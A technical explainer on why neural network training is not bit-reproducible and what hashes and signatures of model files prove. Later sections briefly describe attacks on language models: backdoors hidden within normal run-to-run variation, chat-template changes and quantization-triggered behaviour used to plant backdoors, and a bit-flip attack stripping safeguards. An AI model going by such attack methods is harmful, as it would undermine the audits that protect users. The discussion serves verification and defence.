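A seed gives the same random numbers only with the same generator, the algorithm that produces them. PyTorch uses different generators on ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so the same seed gives different numbers on each. The programming language and other libraries have their own generators, which need their own seeds. If each chip draws from its own sequence, changing the number of chips also changes which random numbers apply to which passage.

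Setting a seed doesn't make the arithmetic deterministic. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares runs that used the same seed but produced different weights. According to the paper, the seed controlled only the shuffling and order of the data, while the backward pass of attention and the additions across GPUs could still vary.

Several worker processes read and prepare batches of data for the GPUs in parallel. If the workers put finished batches into a shared queue, the order of the batches depends on which worker finishes first. *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) describes an industrial system where this made identical runs differ by about 0.5 percent in accuracy, enough to hide the benefit of a new design. Its developers gave each worker its own queue and read the queues in a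 fixed rotation. Together with other stability measures, this reduced the difference to about 0.13 percent. A fixed rotation makes the order repeatable on one machine, but if each worker reads its own share of the files, a machine with eight workers will deliver the batches in a different order from a machine with four.

*On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) notes that a run with a fixed time limit completes more passes through its data on a faster machine, so it stops at a different point. Replaying Gensyn's run on other chips works only because its random numbers and data order don't depend on the machine.

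### What the deterministic settings promise

NVIDIA's 2019 guarantee applied only if seven things stayed the same, according to Riach: the number of GPUs, their architecture, the versions of the driver, of CUDA (NVIDIA's programming platform), of cuDNN and of the framework, and the way the work was distributed. It worked under those conditions. Before Riach's fixes, the final weights from five runs of a small test model on a CPU had sums ranging from −13.6 to −9.0. After the fixes, two runs agreed to the last printed digit. On a GPU, the unfixed runs had differed only from the sixth decimal place onwards.

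Current guarantees are similar. The documentation for PyTorch 2.13, dated May 2026, does not guarantee completely reproducible results across releases, individual code changes or platforms. It also says that processors and GPUs may give different results even with identical seeds. PyTorch's main deterministic setting replaces non-deterministic operations with deterministic ones where these exist, and stops the program with an error at operations known to have no deterministic version. NVIDIA's Megatron Core, a library for training very large models, offers bitwise-deterministic pretraining, but Xin points out that this holds only while the parallelism layout stays fixed. For reproducible results, Intel's mathematics library for ordinary processors requires the same program, the same type of processor instructions and the same number of threads.

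PyTorch has four interchangeable kernels for attention and may switch between them while a program runs. All four have deterministic forward passes, according to the documentation, but by default only the simplest has a deterministic backward pass. PyTorch's strict determinism setting makes two of the others deterministic and disables the fourth, which comes from cuDNN. A milder version of the setting prints a warning but still runs the non-deterministic code. Even when every kernel in use is deterministic, one kernel's output may differ in some bits from another's for the same inputs.

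*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that repeating a text-generation calculation on NVIDIA's GH200 gave the same bits at only 30 percent of positions, even though it involved no backward pass. PyTorch's deterministic mode didn't help. The cause was cuDNN's attention kernel, and with that kernel disabled, every position matched. According to the documentation, the strict setting should have disabled it, so the experiment may have used the milder setting or another version of PyTorch. An auditor would be safer running a calculation twice and comparing the results before relying on the setting.

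### What determinism costs

Fixing the order of addition slows training mainly in the backward pass of attention. FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode in which the processing units add their parts of each query's gradient one after another. Qiang and colleagues, who include engineers at ByteDance, found that this mode reduced backward-pass throughput by up to 37.9 percent on NVIDIA's H800. Most other operations in language-model training already add in a fixed order or can do so with little slowdown. For example, turning off split-K slows training only slightly with the large batches ordinarily used.

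Much of the loss comes from waiting. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so about half of the combinations of queries and keys need no work. The deterministic mode doesn't benefit from this, because units with little to do still wait for their turn to add. In the simplified model that Qiang and colleagues use, a chip has $n$ units, calculating one tile of keys and queries takes time $c$ and adding its result takes time $r$. For $m$ attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention calculation, the total time is about

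$$m\,n\,(c+r) + (n-1)\,r$$

and the best possible schedule takes

$$\frac{m\,(n+1)\,(c+r)}{2},$$

or roughly half as long on a chip with many units. DASH approaches this in two ways. The simpler schedule processes the queries in reverse order, so that units with little work finish early and can start on the next head. The other pairs the largest shares of the keys with the smallest, so that all units have equal amounts of work.

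On real chips, DASH made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. The scheduling model ignores the time units take to signal to one another, and the more elaborate schedule sometimes needs more fast memory than a thread has. If the largest loss and the largest gain occurred in the same configuration, DASH would raise throughput from 62 to about 79 percent of the non-deterministic speed. For the forward and backward passes of a whole language-model layer, the gain over the deterministic baseline was 2 to 10 percent.

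DASH also adds up the parts in a different order from FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. Each gives the same bits every time, but an auditor who used one to check a training run made with the other would probably get a mismatch.

By its own account in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek uses deterministic kernels throughout training with minimal loss of speed. According to Yang and colleagues, each processing unit in DeepSeek's backward pass writes to its own buffer, and the program then adds the buffers in a fixed order. Yang and colleagues also made a compiler use a balanced tree for every reduction, and 19 of their 27 test kernels stayed within 10 percent of their speed when the compiler could choose the order.

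### Which differences a deterministic setting removes

| Source of difference | Does a deterministic setting remove it on one machine? | Can it still change the bits on other hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding inside the chip | Nothing to remove, since the chip repeats it exactly | Yes |
| Atomic additions | Yes, or the program stops with an error | Yes, if the other machine uses a different fixed order |
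| Choice of kernel by timing | Yes, by turning off the timing | Yes |
| Choice of kernel by matrix shape and chip | Usually nothing to remove, since the same inputs lead to the same choice | Yes |
| Library and driver versions | No, the user has to keep them fixed | Yes, if the other machine needs different versions |
| Parallelism layout | No, but the same layout gives the same bits each time | Yes, if the number of chips or the division of work changes |
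| All-reduce algorithm and packing of gradients | Yes, if the user also fixes both | Yes, if the wiring or the number of chips changes |
| Random numbers | Only with fixed seeds for every generator | Yes, between an ordinary processor and a GPU, for example |
| Order of the data | No, the data loader needs its own fixed order | Not if the order is independent of the number of workers and chips |
| Race conditions and faulty chips | No | Yes |

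## How does a difference in the last bit become a different model?

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If a chip rounds one gradient differently in one of two otherwise identical runs, that run's weights change slightly, and the program calculates its next gradient from the changed weights. The runs may stay different even if every later calculation rounds identically. The gap between their weights can shrink or grow, depending on how the loss, which measures the model's error, curves around the current weights.

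### How the gap changes in one step

Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the list of all the weights after $t$ steps and $g(\theta_t)$ is the gradient at those weights. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the steps.

Suppose that a second run has the weights $\theta_t + d_t$, so that $d_t$ is the gap between the runs. As long as the gap is small, the second run's gradient is approximately $g(\theta_t) + H_t d_t$. Here $H_t$ is the Hessian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the gradient changes when each weight changes. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives

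$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\, d_t + r_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged, and $r_t$ is the new rounding difference that step $t$ adds.

In certain directions, the Hessian only stretches or flips the gap, by a factor $\lambda$ that measures the curvature of the loss in that direction. Along such a direction, each step multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example:

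| Curvature $\lambda$ | Factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Halves at each step |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | Grows by 1 percent at each step |
| 21 | −1.1 | Grows by 10 percent at each step and changes sign |

Where the curvature is positive, the loss is shaped like a valley, and both runs move towards the bottom. Where it is negative, the loss is shaped like a ridge, and the runs move down it in different directions. If the curvature is above $2/\eta$, which is 20 here, each step crosses the valley and lands higher on the other side.

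Developers of language models generally use optimizers that rescale the gradient for each weight. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the rescaling as a matrix $P_t$ that multiplies the gradient. The gap between the runs then depends mainly on $\eta P_t H_t$ instead of $\eta H_t$, with extra terms because the rescaling also differs slightly between them.

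### A toy calculation

Take a gap of $10^{-7}$, about the size of one FP32 rounding error in a number near 1, and let it grow by 1 percent at each step. It reaches 1 when

$$10^{-7} \times 1.01^{\,t} = 1, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 10^7}{\ln 1.01} \approx 1{,}620.$$

Gensyn's run took 80,957 steps, so a gap growing at this rate would reach 1 in the first 2 percent of the run. If every step also added a new error of $10^{-7}$ in the same direction, the gap would reach 1 after about 1,160 steps. More precise arithmetic only delays this. With 64-bit numbers, a gap starting at $10^{-16}$ and growing at the same rate would reach 1 after about 3,700 steps.

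In practice, the gap's growth levels off, because the formula holds only while the gap is small. Once the runs are far enough apart, the loss curves differently around each, and the gap may start to shrink in a direction where it had been growing. Both runs also keep reducing the loss on the same data, which limits how far the weights can move. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so the last steps change the weights very little.

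Curvature above $2/\eta$ doesn't always make training diverge. When Farid trained a small transformer (the type of network used in current language models) with gradient descent, several curvatures were 5 to 14 percent above $2/\eta$. Training didn't diverge because the curvature in the direction of the actual steps equaled $2/\eta$.

Measurements only partly support steady exponential growth. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports a clear exponential phase in a simple network, lasting about 30 passes through the training data, at a rate that depended on the learning rate and the starting weights. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that nearly all starting points were sensitive to small differences at a learning rate of about 7.5, the rate at which the network learned fastest. A learning rate low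 enough to suppress the growth could therefore make training much slower.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a larger image classifier, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies deterministically on the same data in the same order. The distance between the copies grew, but not exponentially, and the size of the initial change made almost no difference to it. Perhaps the distance levelled off too early for the exponential phase to show, but they leave the cause open.

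### Repeating the same run

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained each of six image classifiers 16 times with fixed seeds, on the same type of GPU and with the same software. The largest network had 36.5 million weights and sorted pictures into 100 categories. Its best run labelled 80.2 percent of the test images correctly and its worst 77.3 percent. In the most extreme case, accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1 to 90.5 percent, but the test set had only 21 camels, so this was a difference between 8 and 19 correct answers. The accuracy of the smallest network, with 7,206 weights, varied by only 0.1 percentage points.

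Some of this variation may have come from the order of the data, because the software prepared batches in parallel. In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 83.8 percent of the 901 researchers and practitioners who responded didn't know or weren't sure that software and hardware alone could make identical runs differ.

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, separated the sources of variation. In one set of runs they fixed every random choice, including the order of the data, so that the GPU's non-deterministic arithmetic was the only source of variation. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, five times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy averaged 76.60 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 points. Yet on average, two of the models gave different labels to 14.68 percent of the test images. When the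 researchers instead varied the random choices and made the arithmetic deterministic, the figure was 14.89 percent.

The variation was also larger within parts of the data. With 100 categories, accuracy for a single category varied up to 23 times as much as overall accuracy. Some of this is unavoidable, because each category contains only a hundredth of the test images, so a few changed answers make a large difference. In a test on celebrity photographs, with both random choices and arithmetic uncontrolled, the rate at which the model failed to detect the target attribute varied 4.6 times as much for men as for the whole dataset. Photographs of men with that attribute made up only 0.8 percent of the dataset.

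Google's TPU chips are deterministic by design, and repeated runs on them with fixed seeds had exactly the same accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues also put all 50,000 training images into one batch and changed only their order within it. This affects only the order of addition, but the resulting models gave different predictions.

Deterministic training increased GPU time by 1 to 111 percent for ten widely used image classifiers. A small test network with 7 × 7 filters took 7.5 times as long on the P100, an NVIDIA chip from 2016, but about 2.4 times as long on the V100 and twice as long on the T4, both later chips. These slowdowns come mainly from convolutions, which language models rarely use, so we can infer little from them about how much determinism slows attention.

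### One bit is enough

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) looked for the smallest change that would produce this much variation. They trained an image classifier twice with identical settings, except that they moved one randomly chosen starting weight to the next FP32 number, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

After the first pass through the training data, one model was 25.74 percent accurate and the other 25.56 percent. After the third, they were at 41.27 and 30.85 percent. At the end of training they were close again, at 90.12 and 90.0 percent.

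They then repeated the experiment many times, changing a different weight each time, and compared the results with runs in which every source of randomness varied. For the language model, two models disagree when they predict different next words. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Task | Typical score | Disagreement, everything random varied | Disagreement, one bit changed |
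|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.14% correct | 0.56% | 0.30% |
| Small images, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 90.0% correct | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 71.9% correct | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Newspaper text (Penn Treebank) | perplexity 75.49 | 17.4% | 17.7% |

Except on the very easy digit task, changing one bit had about as much effect as changing every random choice. In one test, the result of a single cuDNN operation differed by only 0.003 percent between runs, but training with cuDNN's non-deterministic kernels produced 10.5 percent disagreement on CIFAR-10. This would make sense if the difference between runs grows and then levels off, because the size of the initial difference would affect only how soon the runs reach the plateau. It would also explain why Zhuang and colleagues found that removing just one source of noise hardly helps.

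Linear models, which have no hidden layers, followed almost the same path after a one-bit change and gave identical predictions on every test image. Their loss has no negative curvature, so with a suitable learning rate nothing drives two runs apart. Adding a single hidden layer made the final losses vary more than 10,000 times as much.

### Early and late in training

Kwok and colleagues found that networks are most fragile in the first few steps of training. They compared two models by measuring the barrier between them, which is the rise in loss along a straight line from one set of weights to the other. If there is a barrier, the two runs have settled in different valleys of the loss surface. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to create one. The same perturbations produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5 percent of the way through training, and after the halfway point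 only perturbations of about 10 percent of the scale of the starting weights had any effect. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports large barriers after an early perturbation of $10^{-7}$.

This seems to conflict with Summers and Dinneen, who trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and found nearly as much variation at the end as when the models differed from the start. But they changed the random choices for the rest of the run, a much larger disturbance than one nudge, and they measured the spread in accuracy, not barriers. In any case, two ordinary runs on different chips round differently from the first step, when networks are most sensitive.

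Barriers also appear during fine-tuning, when developers train a language model further on a narrower task. Fine-tuning usually starts from a stable point because the model has already learned a great deal. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older Google language model, on five tasks, the version with the most prior training had the highest barriers on two of them. Longer prior training also made OLMo, an open language model, less stable in some cases when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

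Farid found a related effect in Pythia, a family of open language models. Training made each layer stretch small differences in its input more, although successive layers stretched them in less similar directions. Summers and Dinneen's language model was tiny by current standards, and Kwok and colleagues only fine-tuned theirs, so any estimate of how far two pretraining runs of a large model would diverge extrapolates from smaller cases.

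### What a mismatched digest covers

Models with different digests can behave almost identically. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times to sort scientific papers by subject, with one non-deterministic addition as the only source of variation. All 1,000 sets of weights were different, but the outputs differed by an average of about four parts in a million and the final losses were similar. The runs were short, however, with only ten passes through the data.

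A digest therefore treats these nearly interchangeable models exactly as it treats two ImageNet classifiers that disagree on a seventh of all photographs.

### Are such models the same for practical purposes?

Models trained from the same recipe often have similar average performance, so someone checking a developer's accuracy claim can retrain the model and expect a similar score. In Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.21 percentage points.

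If two recipes are compared by one run each, the worse one can come out ahead. Pham and colleagues trained two networks whose accuracies averaged 91.2 and 90.3 percent, but the worst run of the better network reached 90.4 percent and the best run of the other reached 91.4 percent. Several runs of each are enough to avoid this mistake.

Two models with equal scores can still disagree on individual decisions. If each is wrong on 10 percent of images, they can disagree on up to 20 percent, when their mistakes fall on different images. On CIFAR-10, the actual figure was about half that. Someone refused a loan by a model therefore cannot check the refusal by having the model retrained. Averaging the predictions of many models reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, two groups of 20 models still disagreed on 2.0 percent of images.

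Reproducing a model's decision requires the original weights, and even these may not be enough. Yang and colleagues cite a measurement in which the accuracy of a model with seven billion weights varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs.

If a regulator runs safety tests on one model and the company then serves a retrained copy, average results will probably carry over, but results on rare inputs may not. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* suggests that they don't, at least for prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Zhuang and colleagues' results on small groups of people raise the same concern for medical diagnosis and credit scoring.

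The argument is weakest when someone is looking for a backdoor. Two CIFAR-10 models trained without tampering disagree on about 1,060 of the 10,000 test images, so a deliberate change that affects twenty answers would not stand out. Ordinary test inputs are also unlikely to contain the trigger, and without it the backdoor affects no answers.

Comparing the weights directly doesn't help much either, because two networks can compute the same thing with the neurons in each layer in a different order. Even after Kwok and colleagues rearranged the neurons of their diverged copies to match as closely as possible, the barriers remained. An auditor could train many copies honestly to learn how much they normally vary, but a model with a backdoor could fall well within that range on every input she tries.

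## What does a digest of a weights file prove, and what does it miss?

Once training ends, the weights are a fixed string of bits. Rounding during training affects which bits end up in the file, but everyone who hashes that file gets the same digest as the developer.

*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the library of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, and found seven that could solve almost no programming tasks. Two months later, Patodiya downloaded five of them again and found every byte unchanged. Another user who reproduced one of the failures noted the library's digest, so both could be sure they were discussing the same file. Identical bytes also showed that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, offered one of the seven under two unrelated names.

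### Signing a model

A digest doesn't show who published a file. A published model also usually consists of several files: the weights, a configuration file that describes the network's layers, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers all of them with one signature. It works as follows:

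1. The developer's program hashes every file and writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest.
2. It puts the manifest into a standard layout, so that the same list always produces the same bytes. It can also calculate one root digest for the whole model.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.
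4. The developer publishes the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
5. The user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares each digest with the manifest.

Developers can lose private keys, and thieves can use stolen ones to sign malicious files. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, avoids long-lived keys. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, the developer logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and a Sigstore service issues a certificate that ties the signature to that account. Another service records the signature in a public log.

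A developer could sign two models under the same name, and both would pass verification. The log only makes the second signature public, so somebody has to be watching it to notice. Google, which helped to develop the signing software, claims that the log makes it impossible to give some users a different model from everyone else's, which seems too strong.

Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model and then deleted the model's configuration file. Verification failed, although the weights were intact. If the developer had signed each file separately, users could have combined files from different releases without any signature failing.

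Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the format.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also advises users to verify the files just before loading them into memory. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature can't reveal earlier tampering.

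A developer can also sign statements about how it trained the model or how well the model scored on a test. The signature shows who made the statement, but the user still has to trust the signer that it is true. CoSAI accepts this and suggests that users who discover a false claim should trust that signer less in future. It also notes that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

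### One function, many digests

Two files with different digests can contain networks that calculate exactly the same thing. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies $x$ by its input weight and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then multiplies each result by an output weight and adds the two products. With input weights (1, 2) and output weights (3, 4), it calculates

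$$f(x) = 3\max(0, x) + 4\max(0, 2x).$$

| Version | Input weights | Output weights | Output at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11 |
| Units swapped | 2, 1 | 4, 3 | 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11 |
| First input weight doubled, its output weight halved | 2, 2 | 1.5, 4 | 1.5 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 11 |

The three versions agree at every other value of $x$ too. But the files hold different numbers, so they have three different digests.

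Swapping units works with any activation function, the function that each unit applies to its input. Rescaling needs a function like ReLU, where doubling the input doubles the output. It fails for two other common functions, the sigmoid and tanh, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). With tanh, though, reversing the signs of a unit's input and output weights leaves the network's output the same, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes.

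*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) puts the minimum number of equivalent orderings at the product of the factorials of the hidden layers' widths. A single layer of 58 units has more orderings than there are possible SHA-256 digests, and layers in large language models have thousands of units. The order of a transformer's attention heads is also arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues add that in the original design of attention, one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the key weights, which gives infinitely many equivalent sets of weights.

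These equivalences hold in exact arithmetic, but real chips round. Doubling one weight and halving another introduces no rounding unless a number leaves the format's range, so the outputs should match bit for bit. Multiplying one weight by 3 and dividing another by 3 does introduce rounding. Reordering thousands of units changes the order in which the chip adds their contributions, which may change the last bits of the output.

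Someone could therefore take a published model, shuffle its units and release it as their own, and its digest would match no known digest. CoSAI lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, because others can't release a model under the developer's name. But signatures don't help against a shuffled copy released under another name.

Sorting the units into a standard order before hashing would undo a shuffle, but some equivalent networks would still have different digests. The example above simplifies to $11\max(0, x)$, so input weights (1, 1) with output weights (5, 6) give the same function. Swapping and rescaling can't turn the original into this version, because both operations preserve the product of each unit's two weights. Those products are 3 and 8 in the original and 5 and 6 here. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer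 this can happen only if two units switch on at the same point, as they do here. Deeper networks can have other hidden equivalences. Sorting also doesn't remove rounding differences, so researchers have developed error-tolerant identifiers that survive reordering.

### Converting the file

People often repackage a model without training it further. Large models come in several files, called shards. In 2025, Hugging Face recommended shards of about 20 gigabytes and had a limit of 50, according to Red Hat. Two people who divide the same weights into different shards get different file digests and different manifests.

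Metadata can also change the digest. Patodiya rebuilt four of the failing Ollama files from the published weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a programming model from Alibaba. In each file, all 434 arrays of numbers matched and only metadata such as names and licence details differed. The original and rebuilt files gave identical answers on 15 programming tasks.

Hashing each array separately avoids such false alarms if the comparison ignores their order. Patodiya's first check hashed the arrays in file order and reported every rebuild as different from the original.

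Some metadata in a weights file affects the model's behaviour. A chat template, for example, specifies the markers that show a language model where each message begins and ends. Two files of the programming model DeepSeek-Coder had no template, so Ollama used a generic one, and the model solved 16 of 164 tasks with one file and 18 with the other. When Patodiya supplied the right template, it solved 98 and 101. A digest of the arrays alone would not detect a change to the template, and attackers can use such a change to plant a backdoor.

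Converting weights from BF16 to FP32 changes the file and its digest but none of the values, because every BF16 number has an exact FP32 equivalent. Converting from FP32 to BF16 rounds most of the values.

Quantization goes much further and stores each weight in about 2 to 8 bits, so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The program divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale, and approximates each weight as a small whole number times that scale. With 4 bits, there are only 16 possible whole numbers. Some programs also use an importance matrix, a set of statistics from running the model on sample text that shows where rounding errors matter most.

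Quantization changes a model's behaviour. Ollama's 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved none of the 164 tasks. Versions quantized to 2 bits with an importance matrix solved between 106 and 113, and Ollama's 4-bit version solved 132. Only seven of the 305 Ollama files failed as badly as Ollama's 2-bit version, all of them low-bit versions of small models.

### From the signed weights to the quantized file

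A developer usually signs the full-precision weights, but people who run models on their own computers mostly use quantized files, often made by someone else. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that users can't tell from the developer's signature which quantized file to accept. Whoever made the quantized file can sign it too, but a dishonest person could just as easily sign a backdoored file.

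One way to check that a quantized file came from particular weights is to repeat the quantization and compare digests. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face, and none published enough about the software build for an outsider to do this. When they quantized the same weights with the same program on an Apple computer and an x86 computer, the files differed in three of four formats. The Apple version used fused multiply-adds while searching for the best scales, so it sometimes chose different ones. Turning off fused multiply-adds with one compiler option made the files match in all four formats, with almost no effect on quality.

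The published details also often left out which format each array used. After supplying the formats and the compiler setting, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight published files bit for bit. Quantization is therefore much easier to reproduce than training, and a digest can link a quantized file to its source if the publisher records these details. The publisher also has to supply the importance matrix. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 arrays in the quantized file.

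Even a correct comparison of digests can fail because of byte differences that don't change the weights' values. In two files, for example, an Apple computer and an x86 computer used different codes to store the same blocks of zeros.

### What the digest leaves out

Any change to a weights file gives an unrelated digest, so the digest of a fine-tuned model doesn't reveal which model was fine-tuned. CoSAI recommends signing the model again after each fine-tuning or quantization, with a chain of signatures leading back to the original, but this works only if the people who modify the model take part. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that there is not yet an efficient way to cryptographically tie a model to its training data.

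You also can't tell from a mismatch whether the weights were harmlessly reordered or seriously attacked. Liu and Tsai cite an attack that removed language models' safeguards by flipping at most 25 bits.

A matching digest can be equally misleading if the developer prepared the file with bad intentions. Liu and Tsai describe attacks in which a model behaves normally at full precision and maliciously only after quantization. An inspector could test the signed weights and find nothing wrong, and someone who then quantized them would set off the attack without knowing it.

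The behaviour of a deployed model also depends on things outside the weights file. These include the system prompt, which is text the company adds before the user's message, sampling settings, which determine how much chance is involved in choosing each token, and filters, which block some requests or replies. Companies can also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model, without changing the original file. A signed manifest can cover the tokenizer and any other files in the package, but not what the company adds on its servers. Secure hardware can report the digests of what it has loaded, but only for the items it measures.

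| Change | Digest of the weights file | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units reordered | Changes | Same, apart from rounding |
| Weights divided into different shards | Changes | Same |
| Names or licence details edited | Changes | Same |
| BF16 converted to FP32 | Changes | Same, apart from rounding |
| Weights quantized | Changes | Different, sometimes much worse |
| Adapter loaded from a separate file | Same | Different |
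| System prompt, sampling settings or filters changed | Same | Different |

### What providers call a version

Companies that sell access to models commonly offer dated snapshots and rolling aliases. A dated snapshot has a date in its name, and the company promises not to change the model behind it. A rolling alias points to whichever snapshot the company currently prefers. A customer who requests "model-x" might get "model-x-2026-05-01" until August and "model-x-2026-08-01" afterwards, without changing her program. Requesting the dated name protects her from planned changes, but she can't check that the company keeps its promise. The promise may also cover only the weights, so the company could still change the filters or the number format.

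Names in public libraries can come to refer to different files too. Ollama's tags give a model's name, size and quantization level, but the publisher can put a new file under an old tag. This happened to one of the files in Patodiya's study between two rounds of testing.

The quantization level in a file's name is only approximate. Some files of the smallest Qwen model are labeled 2-bit or 3-bit but use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight, because the model's arrays don't fit the block size of the low-bit formats. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of 23 published versions of another Qwen model from the format names alone, but they reproduced all 23 when they used the exact format of each array.

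Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed by Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Each revision has an identifier, which is a hash calculated from the files, the earlier history and a description of the change. A user who specifies a revision therefore gets the same files every time, instead of the latest ones. People often shorten the identifier, as Liu and Tsai do when they give a revision as 989aa79, the first seven of its 40 characters. Seven are enough to find a revision within one repository, but there are only about 268 million combinations, so an attacker could easily create another revision whose identifier starts with the same seven. Even the full identifier isn't a digest of the model, because two repositories with identical files but different histories have different identifiers.

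A hash therefore identifies a model version if a version means a file. It cannot identify a recipe, unless the training is bitwise reproducible, or a function, because many different files can compute the same one. It also cannot identify a remote service, because the customer has no file to hash and the weights are only part of what produces the replies.

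## Can training be made bit-for-bit identical across hardware?

A digest can tie weights to a training recipe only if everyone who follows the recipe gets the same bits, including people with different chips. Several research groups have shown that this is possible on a small scale. Some force every chip to add numbers in the same order. One group lets the chips' results differ slightly and records enough about the original run to correct the differences, and another does the arithmetic so that the order doesn't matter. These methods usually slow the computation down, and none of the published tests comes near the size of the largest training runs.

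### Fixing the order of addition

The most direct method is to make every chip add the same numbers in the same order. In 2023, Microsoft released RepDL, a library that does this. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) write in *Verde* that, as far as they know, it was the first open-source library of its kind. They extended the approach to language models in RepOps (short for Reproducible Operators), which Gensyn later used for its 1.61-billion-weight run.

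To multiply a matrix $A$ by a matrix $B$, where each row of $A$ has $K$ numbers, RepOps works as follows:

```
for each row i of A, in any order:
    for each column j of B, in any order:
        total = 0
        for k = 1, 2, ..., K, strictly in this order:
            total = total + A[i,k] × B[k,j]
        C[i,j] = total
```

Each entry of the result $C$ is a separate sum, so a GPU can work on many entries at once without changing any of them. Only the additions within one entry have to wait for each other. Two 4096 × 4096 matrices still leave about 16.8 million independent sums, which is plenty to keep a GPU busy. Two 256 × 256 matrices leave only 65,536, and at that size RepOps took about three times as long as PyTorch's usual kernels. With large matrices, it took about 35 percent longer on NVIDIA's T4 and 60 to 70 percent longer on the RTX 3090. (The paper's introduction gives a lower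 figure, under 30 percent.)

Fixing the sums isn't enough, because neural networks also use functions such as the exponential and tanh. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) explains that chips don't have to round these functions correctly, so the math libraries on two platforms can give different results. RepOps therefore includes its own versions of these functions.

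Arun and colleagues measured how much longer whole models took than with PyTorch's ordinary kernels. For each entry below, they reported the result for the batch size with the largest slowdown.

| Model | GPU | Extra time, generating replies | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
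| Llama-3.1-1B | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

DistilBERT did badly partly because it uses small matrices and partly because it relies on several operations that had not been optimized. Both sides of the comparison ran in FP32. Developers mostly train in 16-bit formats, which are faster, so the overhead relative to ordinary training would be higher than the table shows.

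This version of RepOps worked only in FP32 and on a single GPU. It relies on every chip following IEEE 754 for each addition, but NVIDIA's Tensor Cores don't do so with 16-bit numbers. Khattak and colleagues note that the precision of these sums differs between the V100, A100 and H100, so fixing the order of the additions can't by itself make the results agree.

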